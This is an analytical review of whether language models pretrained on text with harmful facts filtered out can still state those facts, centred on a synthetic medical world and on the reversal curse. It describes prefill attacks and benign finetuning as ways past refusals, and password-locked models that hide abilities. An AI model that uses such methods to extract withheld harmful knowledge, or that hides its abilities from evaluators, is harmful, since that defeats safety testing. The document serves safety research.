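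A low score on this test is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger note that a model could hide each fact in a different part of its weights, so retraining on some facts might not recover the others. They tested this by training a model to hide certain birthdays while still stating others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The method can therefore find knowledge that a model withholds selectively, though they doubt that this artificial case represents natural ones.

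MedSafetyWorld would suit this test well. Researchers could teach a filtered model the causes of half the unsafe outcomes and ask about the other half. Because the graph is random, the model could not infer the tested facts from the ones it was taught. This training would also directly teach the model to answer the questions it had refused, which benign finetuning does only indirectly. But the model would get still more practice at reversing facts, so a high score would again reflect both its knowledge and that skill.

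Another approach is to hide an ability on purpose and test which methods recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They then finetuned the locked models on demonstrations without the password. On tasks that require long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions about academic subjects took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Training on one type of problem also recovered performance on others.

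With this design, researchers know that the model has the ability, so a test that doesn't find it has given a wrong result. But a password lock is an artificial way to hide an ability, and a method that unlocks it may fail on knowledge that is inaccessible for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that poor demonstrations recover less of the ability, however many are used.

The Baseline condition can serve as a known positive in MedSafetyWorld because a Baseline model has read the reverse-unsafe statements directly. If the prefill test extracts only half of what that model learned, it probably also misses much of what a filtered model has inferred. The comparison is imperfect because a stored answer may be easier to extract than one the model has to work out.

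Other researchers measure how much training a model needs to relearn a fact, because a fact that is still partly present should come back quickly. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) supports this idea. The researchers taught a model the identifiers of terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms. The model learned all the identifiers of which it had latent knowledge after pretraining, and finished by the tenth epoch. It learned 60% of the others and was still acquiring new ones up to the twentieth.

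A relearning test trains the model on the answer, so a correct reply afterwards doesn't show that the model already knew it. The only evidence is how quickly the model learns. Deeb and Roger object that there is no reliable standard for what counts as fast. If a model recovers a fact in 50 steps, that must be compared with the number of steps it would need to learn a comparable fact from scratch. Some defences also slow finetuning without removing any knowledge. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a mathematical framework for deciding whether finetuning has taught a model something new or brought out what it already knew, which is the distinction relearning tests need to make.

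In a synthetic world, researchers could supply the missing standard by teaching one copy of a filtered model the true statement that diminished mental clarity can be traced to vorprilidon, and another copy the false statement that it can be traced to bendrexexil. Both statements use familiar names, and neither occurs in the filtered text. If models consistently learned the true statements faster across many such pairs, pretraining must have prepared them to do so. This test would reveal even knowledge too weak to produce a correct answer, but it wouldn't show whether the model had already reversed the fact or whether the forward fact merely made the reverse one easier to learn.

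### Checking what the remaining facts imply

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* calls unlearning superficial if the model loses the target fact but keeps other facts that logically imply it. To test for this, researchers list the facts the model still knows, apply a set of inference rules to them, and check whether the target fact can be derived.

Fixed rules work better for family trees than for most human knowledge, so *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) queries the model itself for facts related to the target, accounts for the model's confidence in each, and has a stronger language model judge whether the target can be inferred from them. Later benchmarks test more routes to an unlearned fact. *GONE* (2026) builds chains of two and three links around each fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes six routes, including a chain of relations, an alias, the exclusion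 of every alternative, and reasoning backwards from an outcome.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) summarises earlier findings that erased facts can survive through logical associations and paraphrases. It criticises two widely used unlearning benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, for overlooking whether a model can reconstruct the target fact from related knowledge. Its method works backwards from the target to find which supporting facts to remove. A developer who wanted something less destructive than Filtering-plus would have to solve much the same problem for a pretraining corpus.

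As with closure, a model's knowledge may imply more than the model can work out. A stronger model may infer a conclusion from that knowledge that the tested model would never reach. In the single-hop task, a purely logical test would count 100% of the withheld facts as recoverable under Filtering and 0% under Filtering-plus, without anyone training a model.

### A model that never learns to refuse

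All the models in the MedSafetyWorld comparison learn to refuse during SFT, so when a filtered model fails a prefill question, the cause may be missing knowledge or a refusal that persisted despite the forced opening. Li and colleagues report no run that would distinguish between these explanations.

The most direct test would be to finetune the same filtered model without any refusals. Researchers would replace every reverse-unsafe question in the existing SFT set with an additional harmless one, keeping the amount of training the same. Then they would ask the 500 held-out harmful questions plainly. Because this model would not have been trained to refuse, its score would reflect what it can work out rather than whether it declines to answer.

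Suppose, for illustration, that the prefill test gave 20% and this control gave 60%. Refusals would then be hiding most of the knowledge even under the prefill test, and published prefill rates would seriously understate how much the model knows. If both gave 20%, the prefill test would be recovering nearly all the model could say, and failures on the other 80% would reflect an inability to reverse the fact. A developer in the first case would have far more knowledge to keep the model from revealing, and couldn't treat a low attack success rate as proof that the knowledge is absent.

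The control would need three comparison models. A Baseline model finetuned in the same way would show how well a model of this size answers when it has been trained on the harmful statements. A Filtering-plus model given the same finetuning would give the guessing rate directly. Another filtered model, finetuned only on forward questions, would show how much the practice with safe reverse questions contributes, although it might fail because it had never answered a question in that format. These runs would take little compute because the pretrained models already exist and each needs only about 310 more updates.

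## What did models trained on the filtered worlds reveal?

The model learned harmful information even though the statements containing it had been removed from its pretraining data. In the single-hop task, Li and colleagues pretrained a model on text without any reverse-unsafe passages. After supervised finetuning, it could still name a correct compound for 30.60% of the harmful questions on the prefill test, and for 43.20% after benign finetuning.

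The table shows the four data-only conditions. Each rate comes from 500 questions, so it converts directly to a number of correct answers.

| Condition | Reverse-unsafe text | Prefill test | After benign finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Kept | Plotted, no value printed | Plotted, no value printed |
| Filtering | Dropped | 30.60% (153 of 500) | 43.20% (216 of 500) |
| Filtering-plus | Dropped, along with all other text on unsafe outcomes | Close to zero | Close to zero |
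| Rewrite | Reworded as a warning | 43.00% (215 of 500) | 62.00% (310 of 500) |

Li and colleagues show Baseline's rates only as a point on a chart, so there is no exact figure for how much the two tests can extract from a model trained on the harmful statements. The comparison also covers only the single-hop task, because the published two-hop rates come from models finetuned to write safety verdicts.

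### Too many correct answers for luck

The filtered model answered 153 of the 500 questions correctly, while even a model that always named the best-connected compound in the world should get only about 3 right.

The Filtering-plus model's score supports this calculation. If the scoring program were too lenient, or if the models tended to list many names in each reply, that model should have scored points too, but it scored almost none. The filtered model's answers must therefore come from text that Filtering keeps and Filtering-plus drops. That text includes the forward-unsafe passages and probably also the co-occurrence passages that mention unsafe outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show which the model used.

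The Filtering-plus model's near-zero results are better explained by missing knowledge than by firmer refusal. Firmer refusal could account for the result with a forced opening. The phrase "diminished mental clarity" never appeared in the model's pretraining data, and if it later appeared only in questions the model learned to refuse, a forced opening might not be enough to overcome the refusal. But benign finetuning tends to weaken refusals, and the model stayed close to zero on that test as well.

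The 153 answers may not all have been latent. Li and colleagues give no refusal rate for plain questions in MedSafetyWorld, so the model might have given some of these answers without a forced opening.

### How far off could the rates be?

The rates would have been slightly different by chance with another set of 500 questions from the same world. The usual formula gives a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, so the filtered model's true prefill rate could plausibly be from 26.6% to 34.6%.

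The formula treats the questions as independent, which they may not be. If a tenth of the outcomes are unsafe, the 500 questions cover at most 150 different outcomes, and a model that can name one cause of an outcome may do better on other questions about the same outcome. In the extreme case, where the model answers either all or none of the questions about each outcome correctly, the sampling error would be about 7 points.

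Neither figure includes variation between training runs or between worlds. A model trained on the same text from a different random start might learn to reverse more or fewer of the facts, and a newly drawn graph would have different edges and unsafe outcomes. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for MedSafetyWorld. They give plus-or-minus figures for their web-trained models after further finetuning, the largest a little over 5 points, but those models are more than ten times the size and learned from different text. The paper also gives two pretraining batch sizes for MedSafetyWorld, 64 in the main text and 128 in the appendix, so anyone repeating the runs will have to choose between them.

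The finetuning format also seems to matter. A model that learned to write safety verdicts only during SFT reached 44.20% on the prefill test, almost 14 points above the 30.60% result. If both models had read the same filtered text, as the design suggests, the change in finetuning alone caused that difference. The 30.60% therefore measures one model after one kind of finetuning, and we shouldn't read it as the share of withheld facts that pretraining left in the weights.

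None of these errors could plausibly reduce 153 correct answers to 3, so the main finding holds. Comparisons between conditions are less certain. Rewrite's prefill rate is 12.4 points higher than Filtering's, which is about four standard errors if the choice of questions is the only source of randomness. But each condition was run only once, so part of that gap could come from variation between runs. The gap after benign finetuning is in the same direction and larger, at 18.8 points, but it isn't independent evidence because it comes from the same two pretrained models.

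All the rates come from one architecture with 135 million parameters, trained on worlds generated by one procedure. They show that such a model can state facts its developers withheld, but not how the rate would change with a larger model or with text that repeats each fact less often. Every forward fact about a single compound appears in 1,400 wordings in these worlds, and a world with 14 wordings per fact might give a very different result.

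### What benign finetuning added

Benign finetuning raised the filtered model's score from 153 correct answers to 216. Li and colleagues do not report how many questions the model got right on both tests. If the 216 include all of the original 153, the two tests together recovered 43.2% of the answers. If the two sets do not overlap, the total is 369, or 73.8%. The true figure is probably closer to the lower end, because a fact that is easy to reverse on one test should usually be easy to reverse on the other. Either way, the prefill test missed at least 63 answers that the model could give after a little more training. Some of the 63 may reflect practice at reversing facts rather than weaker refusals, since it is unclear whether the harmless data included such practice.

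Image generators also became less safe after harmless finetuning. *No Safe Dose* finetuned all its models on Alchemist, a collection of images chosen for their looks, which four safety judges all labelled entirely safe. The share of unsafe images rose for every model, including those whose pretraining pool contained no images labelled unsafe. The paper concludes that developers should treat safety gained by filtering as a starting point that later training can erode. The parallel with MedSafetyWorld is loose, since an image can be unsafe without conveying any particular fact. The result still suggests that testing a filtered model once, before customers finetune it, is not enough.

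### Why warnings gave away more than deletion

Rewrite keeps every harmful passage but rewords it with a template that describes the unsafe outcome as dangerous. The model trained on this data gave 62 more correct answers than the filtered model on the prefill test and 94 more after benign finetuning.

This is probably because a warning that names the compound and the outcome still states the link between them. The scoring program checks only for the correct name, so a model that recites the warning gets credit for answering. This scoring seems right, because someone who wants to cause harm can ignore the warning and use the name.

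The direction of the warnings may also matter. For safe outcomes, the corpus contains about 420 reverse passages for each single edge, compared with 1,400 forward ones. Suppose the warnings are as common as the reverse passages. If they all lead from the compound to the outcome, they add 420 statements to the 1,400 that the model already reads, and it is hard to see why this would help so much. If they lead from the outcome to the compound, they train the model on exactly what the harmful questions test. The size of the gap suggests that many of the warnings kept the original direction, from outcome to compound, though one run per condition is weak evidence for this.

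Li and colleagues present the Rewrite result as unsafe generalization that simple rewriting fails to eliminate. But if the warnings state the links, a model can name vorprilidon by recalling what it read, without inferring anything. The evidence that models derive withheld facts from harmless text therefore comes from the Filtering result.

Rewrite is useful as a rough substitute for the missing Baseline values. Its training data apparently included the answers, yet the prefill test recovered only 43% of them. The model either failed to learn the rest or learned them but didn't output them. On both tests, deleting the harmful statements instead of turning them into warnings led to only about 30% fewer correct answers.

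Rewriting could still help a model recognise questions it should refuse when somebody asks them plainly, because the warnings mark each unsafe outcome as dangerous. The prefill and benign finetuning tests would largely miss this benefit because they are designed to get past refusals.

Work on web text is also more favourable. *Safety Pretraining* combines rewording with three other steps and reports that attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam et al., 2026) reports that removing and rephrasing harmful text can make models more robust.

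These findings are compatible with the failure of Rewrite. Safety benchmarks for web-trained models mostly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and a model can comply less often without losing any facts. Reading many warnings about real dangers may also help a model recognise new ones, because poisonings, for example, have much in common. In MedSafetyWorld, the program picks the unsafe outcomes at random, so a warning about one doesn't help the model recognise another. Rewording may therefore shape behaviour better on real text, but it fails to withhold a fact whenever the new sentence still contains it.

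### Did Filtering-plus ruin the model?

Filtering-plus was the only data-only condition that kept the model from naming harmful compounds, but Li and colleagues report that it lowered the general capability score from 73.46% to 53.89%. They don't name the condition that scored 73.46%. They attribute the drop to Filtering-plus discarding so much useful knowledge that the model has "too little data to answer safe queries well".

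The score may have fallen only because Filtering-plus deliberately removed the answers to forward-unsafe questions, one of the three classes of question behind the score. If the three classes count equally and the model got none of the forward-unsafe questions right, it averaged 3 × 53.89% ÷ 2, or about 80.8%, on the other two classes, which is higher than the comparison model's overall score. Under the same assumptions, the two models would have done equally well on those two classes if the comparison model had answered 58.7% of the forward-unsafe questions correctly, and the removed answers would then account for the whole drop.

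The design of the world gives some support to this reading. Filtering-plus keeps every sentence about safe outcomes, and because the graph is random, the model needs none of the deleted sentences to learn those facts. However, the model gets less language training overall, which could hurt its performance.

But the estimate of 80.8% is sensitive to both assumptions:

| Share of the general score from forward-unsafe questions | Filtering-plus model's score on them | Implied average on the other questions |
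|---|---|---|
| One third | 0% | 80.8% |
| One third | 15% | 73.3% |
| One third | 50% | 55.8% |
| 7% | 0% | 58% |

If the program accepts any true effect of a compound, the model could score well above zero on forward-unsafe questions. For example, if vorprilidon also causes a safe outcome, the Filtering-plus model could have learned that effect and given it as the answer. If half of all outcomes are unsafe, about 55% of the compounds in these questions should also have a safe effect, and if a tenth are unsafe, about 78% should. A model that often got credit this way would have to do much worse on the remaining questions to end up at 53.89%, which would support the view that Filtering-plus did broad damage.

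It is also unclear how much each class of question counts toward the overall score. The table of settings lists 500 test questions per class, which would make each class a third of the score. But elsewhere in the appendix, Li and colleagues write that the test set keeps the same proportion of safe and unsafe questions as the full data. In that case, if a tenth of the outcomes are unsafe, forward-unsafe questions would make up only about 7% of the score, and getting them all wrong could not explain a drop of nearly 20 points. The printed score of 53.89% doesn't fit 500 questions per class either, because no whole number of correct answers out of 1,500 rounds to that percentage.

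Separate scores for the three classes would show whether filtering also made the model worse at questions about safe outcomes. If it didn't, a developer could weigh the protection against a known list of lost facts. If it did, the model would also have lost knowledge that nobody meant to remove.

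## How can a model state a fact that its training text never stated?

A model can derive a withheld fact in three ways. Inversion reverses a stated fact, from "vorprilidon leads to diminished mental clarity" to "diminished mental clarity can be traced to vorprilidon". Composition joins two stated facts, for example that a compound produces a mediator and that the mediator produces an outcome. Induction recovers a hidden fact from many pieces of evidence, none of which is enough by itself.

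Inversion is the only one of the three mechanisms that can produce a withheld fact in MedSafetyWorld's single-hop task, because the task has no intermediate links to join and the random graph provides no indirect evidence of what a compound does. The filtered model's 153 correct answers are therefore puzzling, since most experiments have found that models trained by next-token prediction are very bad at inversion.

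### Why models fail to turn facts round

Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. They trained models on descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and found that the models could not produce the name when given the description. Allen-Zhu and Li studied the same problem under the name "inverse knowledge search". *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li found models failed at this search even when the models wrote out their reasoning.

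*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes a training fact as *A R B*, where *R* is a relation, and its valid inverse as *B R*⁻¹ *A*. To state the inverse, a model must swap the names and also replace the relation with its inverse. In MedSafetyWorld, the inverse of "leads to" is "can be traced to". Swapping only the names would give the false statement "diminished mental clarity leads to vorprilidon".

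The usual explanation of the curse starts from how pretraining works. When a model trains on "vorprilidon leads to diminished mental clarity", its weights change so that the first words make the last ones more likely. This raises P(outcome | compound), the probability of the outcome given the compound. The sentence gives no practice at predicting the compound from the outcome. In principle the second probability follows from the first by Bayes' rule:

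P(*a* | *c*) = P(*c* | *a*) P(*a*) / Σ P(*c* | *a*′) P(*a*′)

Here *a* is a compound, *c* is an outcome, and the sum runs over all 10,000 compounds *a*′. A perfect reasoner could evaluate this formula, but nothing in ordinary training makes a network do so before it writes the next word. *DiffER* (2026) summarises a related account in which some of a model's layers work like a one-way lookup table, so that the model can retrieve the outcome from the name "vorprilidon" but not the name from the outcome.

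### Models can learn the inverse relation and still fail

A reversed question can change the relation, the order of the names, or both. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested these changes separately in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. Suppose a model has read "Adam is the father of Ben". To answer "Who is the son of Adam?", it needs the inverse relation, but the names stay in their training order, with Adam before Ben. To answer "Who is the father of Ben?", it can use the original relation but must recall Adam when given Ben.

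Zhu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text about invented families and friends. The training graphs stated each relationship in both directions. For testing, the researchers used another 500 graphs that stated each relationship in only one direction. With 2,000 training graphs, the models correctly answered more than 95% of the questions that needed the inverse relation but kept the names in their original order.

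They also put facts about unfamiliar people into the prompt and tested whether models could give the inverse relations. Models began to complete sentences stating these relations correctly after training on more than about 2,000 graphs, and accuracy then rose sharply to over 95%. They needed more than about 20,000 graphs to answer questions about the same relations, and accuracy reached roughly 85%. Varying the wording of the training text also helped. With 10,000 graphs, accuracy at completing sentences with inverse relations rose from 13.5% with one version of each graph's text to 95% with ten.

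But accuracy was far lower on questions that reversed the order of the names, even for symmetric relations such as friendship. The models had read many other relationships with the names in both orders, but they did not generalize from these to relationships they had read in only one order. The gap almost disappeared for jobs, which the text stated in both orders for each person. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from word order, though most of their results come from single runs.

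A harmful question in MedSafetyWorld changes both the relation and the order. The model should be able to learn the relation, because the filtered text states about 10,000 single-compound facts in both directions if half of the outcomes are unsafe, and about 18,000 if a tenth are. Getting from an outcome to a compound that always came before it is harder.

### A rule, or two separate facts?

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the single-hop task. They invented 1,000 entities and 20 relations and generated 20,000 facts, as many as MedSafetyWorld has single edges. The models trained on 99% of these facts in both directions. For the other 200, the models trained only on the forward direction and were then tested on the reverse.

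The model trained by ordinary next-token prediction scored close to 0% despite seeing many two-way examples, which suggests that such examples aren't enough to teach it a general inverse rule. The researchers got similarly poor results on three other collections of facts, for which they finetuned a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters.

Masked training, in which the model fills in hidden words, solved the problem on the same 200 facts, with two versions scoring 100% and 99.5%. But filling the gap in "____ leads to diminished mental clarity" gives the model direct practice at naming the compound. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the first entity, accuracy fell to 0% on all three collections where they could run the comparison.

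The researchers then looked for signs of a rule inside the successful models. If a model stored a fact once and could read it both ways, its internal states for the forward and reverse versions should be similar, but they were far apart. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its own reverse. For one of the two training methods, the classifier could not distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact. For the other, it mostly confused the step with one to another fact about the same entity. The models therefore seem to have stored the forward and reverse versions as separate facts, although these tests would miss a nonlinear rule.

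In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found models with something like a real rule. They invented 1,000 families of ten people and withheld every "father" and "mother" fact for half of the families. To name a child's father in those families, a model had to reverse a "son" or "daughter" fact and work out which parent was male.

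The result depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step and so discourages a model from memorising each fact separately. Kim and colleagues tried nine values with three random starts each. All 27 models learned their training facts perfectly, but those with weight decay below 1.0 failed on the withheld ones. At higher values, some models still failed and others were almost perfect. Of the two models they studied in detail, one scored below 40% and the other above 98%. Guessing among a family's three fathers would score about 33%.

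In the successful model, relations behaved like matrices. Suppose vectors *s* and *o* represent two people and a matrix *M* represents a relation. The score *s*ᵀ*Mo* should be close to 1 if the relation holds between them and close to 0 otherwise. Since *s*ᵀ*Mo* = *o*ᵀ*M*ᵀ*s*, transposing the matrix gives the inverse relation without further learning. Multiplying two matrices gives a composed relation, such as the husband of someone's mother. A test for this structure reached over 95% accuracy in the middle layers of the successful model and stayed near chance in the failed one.

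So a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can learn an inverse rule. It is less clear that a MedSafetyWorld model would, because Li and colleagues used no weight decay, and every model that Kim and colleagues trained that way failed. The comparison isn't decisive, because the experiments differ in other ways. Li and colleagues made a single pass over text with hundreds of wordings per fact, which may also discourage rote learning, and their model had to choose among 10,000 compounds instead of a few relatives.

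In another exception, a small amount of harmless text helped a model answer reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes finetuning a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 invented pairs of spouses, and separately on 100 pairs of parents and children. With forward facts alone, the model never answered a reversed question correctly. The researchers then added statements that linked each name to itself, like "Bob's name is Bob". Accuracy rose to nearly 50%, although these statements contain no information about who is married to whom.

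### Searching for the answer at test time

Reasoning models have another way around the curse because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. They can propose a name, recall the forward fact about it, and check whether that fact matches the question. This is the compound-by-compound search described earlier, except that the model runs it alone.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that could already reason in writing. They finetuned it on new facts, including the celebrity data of Berglund and colleagues, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to teach it to search its own memory. They tested it on 30 celebrities whom it had never been asked to name from a description.

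Without written reasoning, the finetuned model failed even with 16 attempts at each question. With reasoning, it found some of the names. In one example, it goes through more than a dozen celebrities, recalls what each is known for, and rejects those who are not the diver it is looking for. But the model often made mistakes when checking candidates, and its accuracy on a single attempt remained low. It did much better with all the training facts in the prompt.

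This kind of search can't explain the MedSafetyWorld result. The celebrity data has only 120 names, while a MedSafetyWorld model would have to check about 700 compounds on average to find a correct one. The model is also finetuned to answer in a single sentence.

For reasoning models, though, the result weakens the case that the reversal curse offers protection. A model whose training text never listed the drugs that cause an effect, and that can't name one immediately, may still find one by going through drugs and recalling the effects of each. This search needs only forward facts, which MedSafetyWorld's Filtering condition keeps.

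### Joining two facts

Composition is easy when a model can write down the intermediate step. Once it writes the mediator's name, that name becomes part of the text it reads, and it only has to recall what it learned about the mediator. Chaudhry and colleagues found that, on questions that required joining two facts from finetuning, their reasoning model came close to the accuracy of a model with all the facts in its prompt. It also did well on some reversals that it could solve indirectly, through other facts. Its gains carried over to a second set of facts that it had not practised reasoning about.

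If a model doesn't write out its steps, it has to identify the mediator and use it in a single pass through its layers. The evidence on whether models can do this is mixed. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) cites two 2024 studies which found that standard language models can do it to some extent. Those models were trained on ordinary text, which may also contain the combined fact.

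Models have done less well in controlled experiments. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built a synthetic corpus with questions whose intermediate entity never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer and two looped models, which pass their input through the same layers more than once, answered almost none of them.

Zhang and Chen then designed models that feed the intermediate entity into the second loop as if it were a word in the text. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. This suggests that the standard models fail partly because they hold the intermediate entity in a form they can't use to retrieve the next fact. When the new models were trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, their accuracy rose and later declined. After the decline, they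 could still recall both facts separately but had become worse at the second step.

Larger models also struggle when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contains three people's birth years, three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about when one of these other people was born. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. After training on a trillion tokens, only transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Zhu and colleagues tested whether models could infer a grandfather from two "father" statements in the prompt. Accuracy was near 0% after training on 50,000 graphs and 47.6% after 100,000.

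One MedSafetyWorld model did well on the two-hop task, although these results might suggest that it should fail. Li and colleagues taught this model to write safety verdicts only during SFT. It named a correct pair of compounds for 64.20% of the harmful questions when its reply began with the "Safe" tag, and for 2.20% when its reply began with "The". Even the lower rate, 11 answers out of 500, is far above chance.

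The two-hop task is easier than Zhang and Chen's experiment in two ways. First, most mediators in a withheld chain should also occur in chains that lead to safe outcomes, so the model has seen them in two-hop examples. Second, the model may write down the mediators before it names the compounds. To measure composition without written steps, the researchers would have to count only replies that name the compounds immediately.

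### Recovering a fact from scattered evidence

Induction differs from inversion and composition because no small set of statements implies the hidden fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, a single distance between City 50337 and another city is consistent with many locations, and only many distances together identify City 50337 as Paris.

A plausible explanation is that training favours one change that improves many predictions at once. A model that treats "City 50337" as another name for Paris can predict thousands of distances from geography it has already learned, instead of memorising each one separately.

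*Connecting the Dots* reports the same ability in other tasks. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. The models that learned to define unnamed functions could also compute those functions' inverses. This depends on arithmetic, so it is only an apparent exception to the reversal curse. For example, a model that has worked out that a function triples its input can reverse it by dividing by three. A model cannot calculate the name "vorprilidon" from "diminished mental clarity" in the same way.

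Later work has found induction in a different setting. Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on choices that followed a hidden pattern, such as always taking the risky option. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), these models described themselves as risky in some circumstances, although they had trained only on the choices. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats this and the city experiment as examples of the same ability, which it defines as inferring common patterns from observations in the training data. The finding supports the general claim of *Connecting the Dots*, but it concerns a model's own behaviour rather than censored facts.

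MedSafetyWorld's graph is random, so a model can't recover its individual facts by induction. It could, however, induce the inverse rule from thousands of safe facts that it reads in both directions. This is one possible explanation of the single-hop result.

### Which explanation fits the single-hop result?

The filtered model could have acquired its answers in at least three ways, and more than one may have contributed. It may have learned a general inverse rule from the reverse text about safe outcomes. It may have learned the links directly from co-occurrence passages that mention the outcome before the compound. Or SFT may have created the ability to answer reverse questions by training the model on those about safe outcomes.

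The model may learn a **general inverse rule**. This is closest to Li and colleagues' interpretation, that the model could "reason from benign knowledge" to a way of causing harm. Kim and colleagues show that such rules are possible. But Coda-Forno and colleagues trained their model on 99% of the facts in both directions and still found almost no reversal with ordinary next-token training. Zhu and colleagues also found poor results whenever the order of the names changed.

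MedSafetyWorld might succeed where those experiments failed because it states each fact in far more wordings. Coda-Forno and colleagues varied their sentences only by adding up to five random tokens before and after. Zhu and colleagues found that varied wording helps models learn relations, but neither experiment shows that it overcomes the problem of word order.

As a control, Li and colleagues could vary the amount of reverse-safe text, using zero, one or ten reverse passages for every ten forward ones instead of three. If the model relies on a rule learned from this text, its accuracy on the withheld facts should fall to near zero when the text is removed. Li and colleagues could also vary the number of facts that appear in both directions separately from the number of wordings per fact, because the model could be learning the rule from either.

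Li and colleagues report no such runs. Zhu and colleagues ran the closest published experiment. They varied the number of two-way training graphs and found that reverse-order accuracy stayed far below forward-order accuracy, but their corpus was much smaller and had at most ten versions of each graph's text.

Co-occurrence passages could let a model state a withheld fact without relying on a rule. The corpus has about 560 of them for each single edge. If Filtering keeps those about unsafe outcomes, as its description suggests, and half mention the outcome first, the training text contains about 280 passages per withheld fact in reverse order, for example with "diminished mental clarity" before "vorprilidon". Each safe fact has about 420 reverse passages.

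Next-token training on a passage that puts the outcome before the compound directly trains the model to predict the compound from the outcome, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found to be necessary for reversal. Such a passage also resembles the job facts that Zhu and colleagues tested, which appeared in both orders and showed almost no gap. If the co-occurrence passages do put the outcome first, this training is the most likely explanation of the single-hop result. But Li and colleagues print no example of these passages, so their word order is unknown.

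The forward passages could have the same result, because a template might name the effect before the compound, as in "Diminished mental clarity was the main effect of vorprilidon". The samples that Li and colleagues print all name the compound first, but the corpus uses 1,400 templates.

If the training text includes passages that name the outcome before the compound, the result would be closer to leakage than to inference. The filter would have removed every sentence saying that the outcome can be traced to the compound, but left hundreds that mention the two names in that order. Developers should still worry about this, since a filter that looks for harmful claims in web text could easily leave such mentions in. A broader filter would be the remedy for leakage, but a model that had learned a general inverse rule could also reverse facts whose names never appear in the harmful order.

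Researchers could test this explanation with two controls. They could replace all co-occurrence passages about unsafe outcomes with the same number of forward passages, so that each name appears equally often. Or they could keep the co-occurrence passages but put the compound first in every one. Either way, they would also have to check the word order of the forward templates. If the co-occurrence text supplied the links, accuracy should fall to near zero.

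A more efficient design would test both word orders in one model. It would put the outcome first for a random half of the unsafe outcomes and the compound first for the rest, then compare accuracy on the two halves. Because both halves would come from the same training run, differences between runs could not affect the comparison. Li and colleagues report neither these controls nor this comparison.

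The two-hop result already offers some evidence. The two-hop corpus contains no co-occurrence passages, so the model that reached 64.20% must have found its answers another way. As noted earlier, it is unclear whether the two-hop text traces unsafe outcomes back to their mediators. If it does, the model only had to join two links, and its success is weak evidence about the single-hop task. If it doesn't, the model reversed at least one link without co-occurrence text, which would be good evidence for a general rule. Li and colleagues could settle this without training another model by publishing the program that generates the corpus.

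**Finetuning on reverse questions.** SFT probably did not teach the model to reverse facts from scratch. By earlier estimates, the SFT set has about 4,700 reverse questions that the model learns to answer, and it trains on each twice. The pretraining text has 4 to 8 million reverse passages about single compounds and safe outcomes, depending on the share of outcomes that are unsafe. If those millions of examples did not teach the model to reverse facts, a few thousand more are unlikely to have done so.

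SFT may still determine how much of the skill a test reveals. Zhu and colleagues found that models needed about ten times as many training graphs to answer inverse questions as to complete inverse sentences. The model that learned to write safety verdicts had a higher single-hop prefill rate, which also suggests that SFT affects the result.

The simplest control, which needs no new training, is to prompt the filtered base model with "diminished mental clarity can be traced to" and check which compound it names. The passages about safe outcomes already contain this kind of sentence, and the model has not yet been trained to refuse. If it names a correct compound as often as the finetuned model does, SFT did not create the skill. If it fails, researchers could finetune one copy with the safe reverse questions and another without them, to test whether training on those questions produces the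 skill.

Li and colleagues tested their web-trained models before finetuning by having them complete harmful texts, but they report no such test for MedSafetyWorld. Zhu and colleagues tested sentence completion before SFT. When the prompt contained the forward fact, their models could often supply the inverse, so pretraining alone can teach an inverse relation. However, the test did not require the models to retrieve a fact from their weights in reverse order.

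The table shows what each explanation predicts for the filtered model if it is the only one at work.

| Change | General inverse rule | Co-occurrence passages | Skill created by SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove reverse-safe text from pretraining | Near zero | Little change | Little change |
| Drop co-occurrence text about unsafe outcomes | Little change | Near zero | Little change |
| Put the compound first in all text about unsafe outcomes | Little change | Near zero | Little change |
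| Test the base model by sentence completion | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The first change could be misleading on its own. A model that has never read the words "can be traced to" may not understand the question, even if it has learned the link from co-occurrence passages. Its score would then fall for a reason unrelated to any inverse rule. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the reverse text for a few hundred safe outcomes, enough to teach the phrase but perhaps too little to teach a general rule.

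## Do filtered models trained on real text show the same thing?

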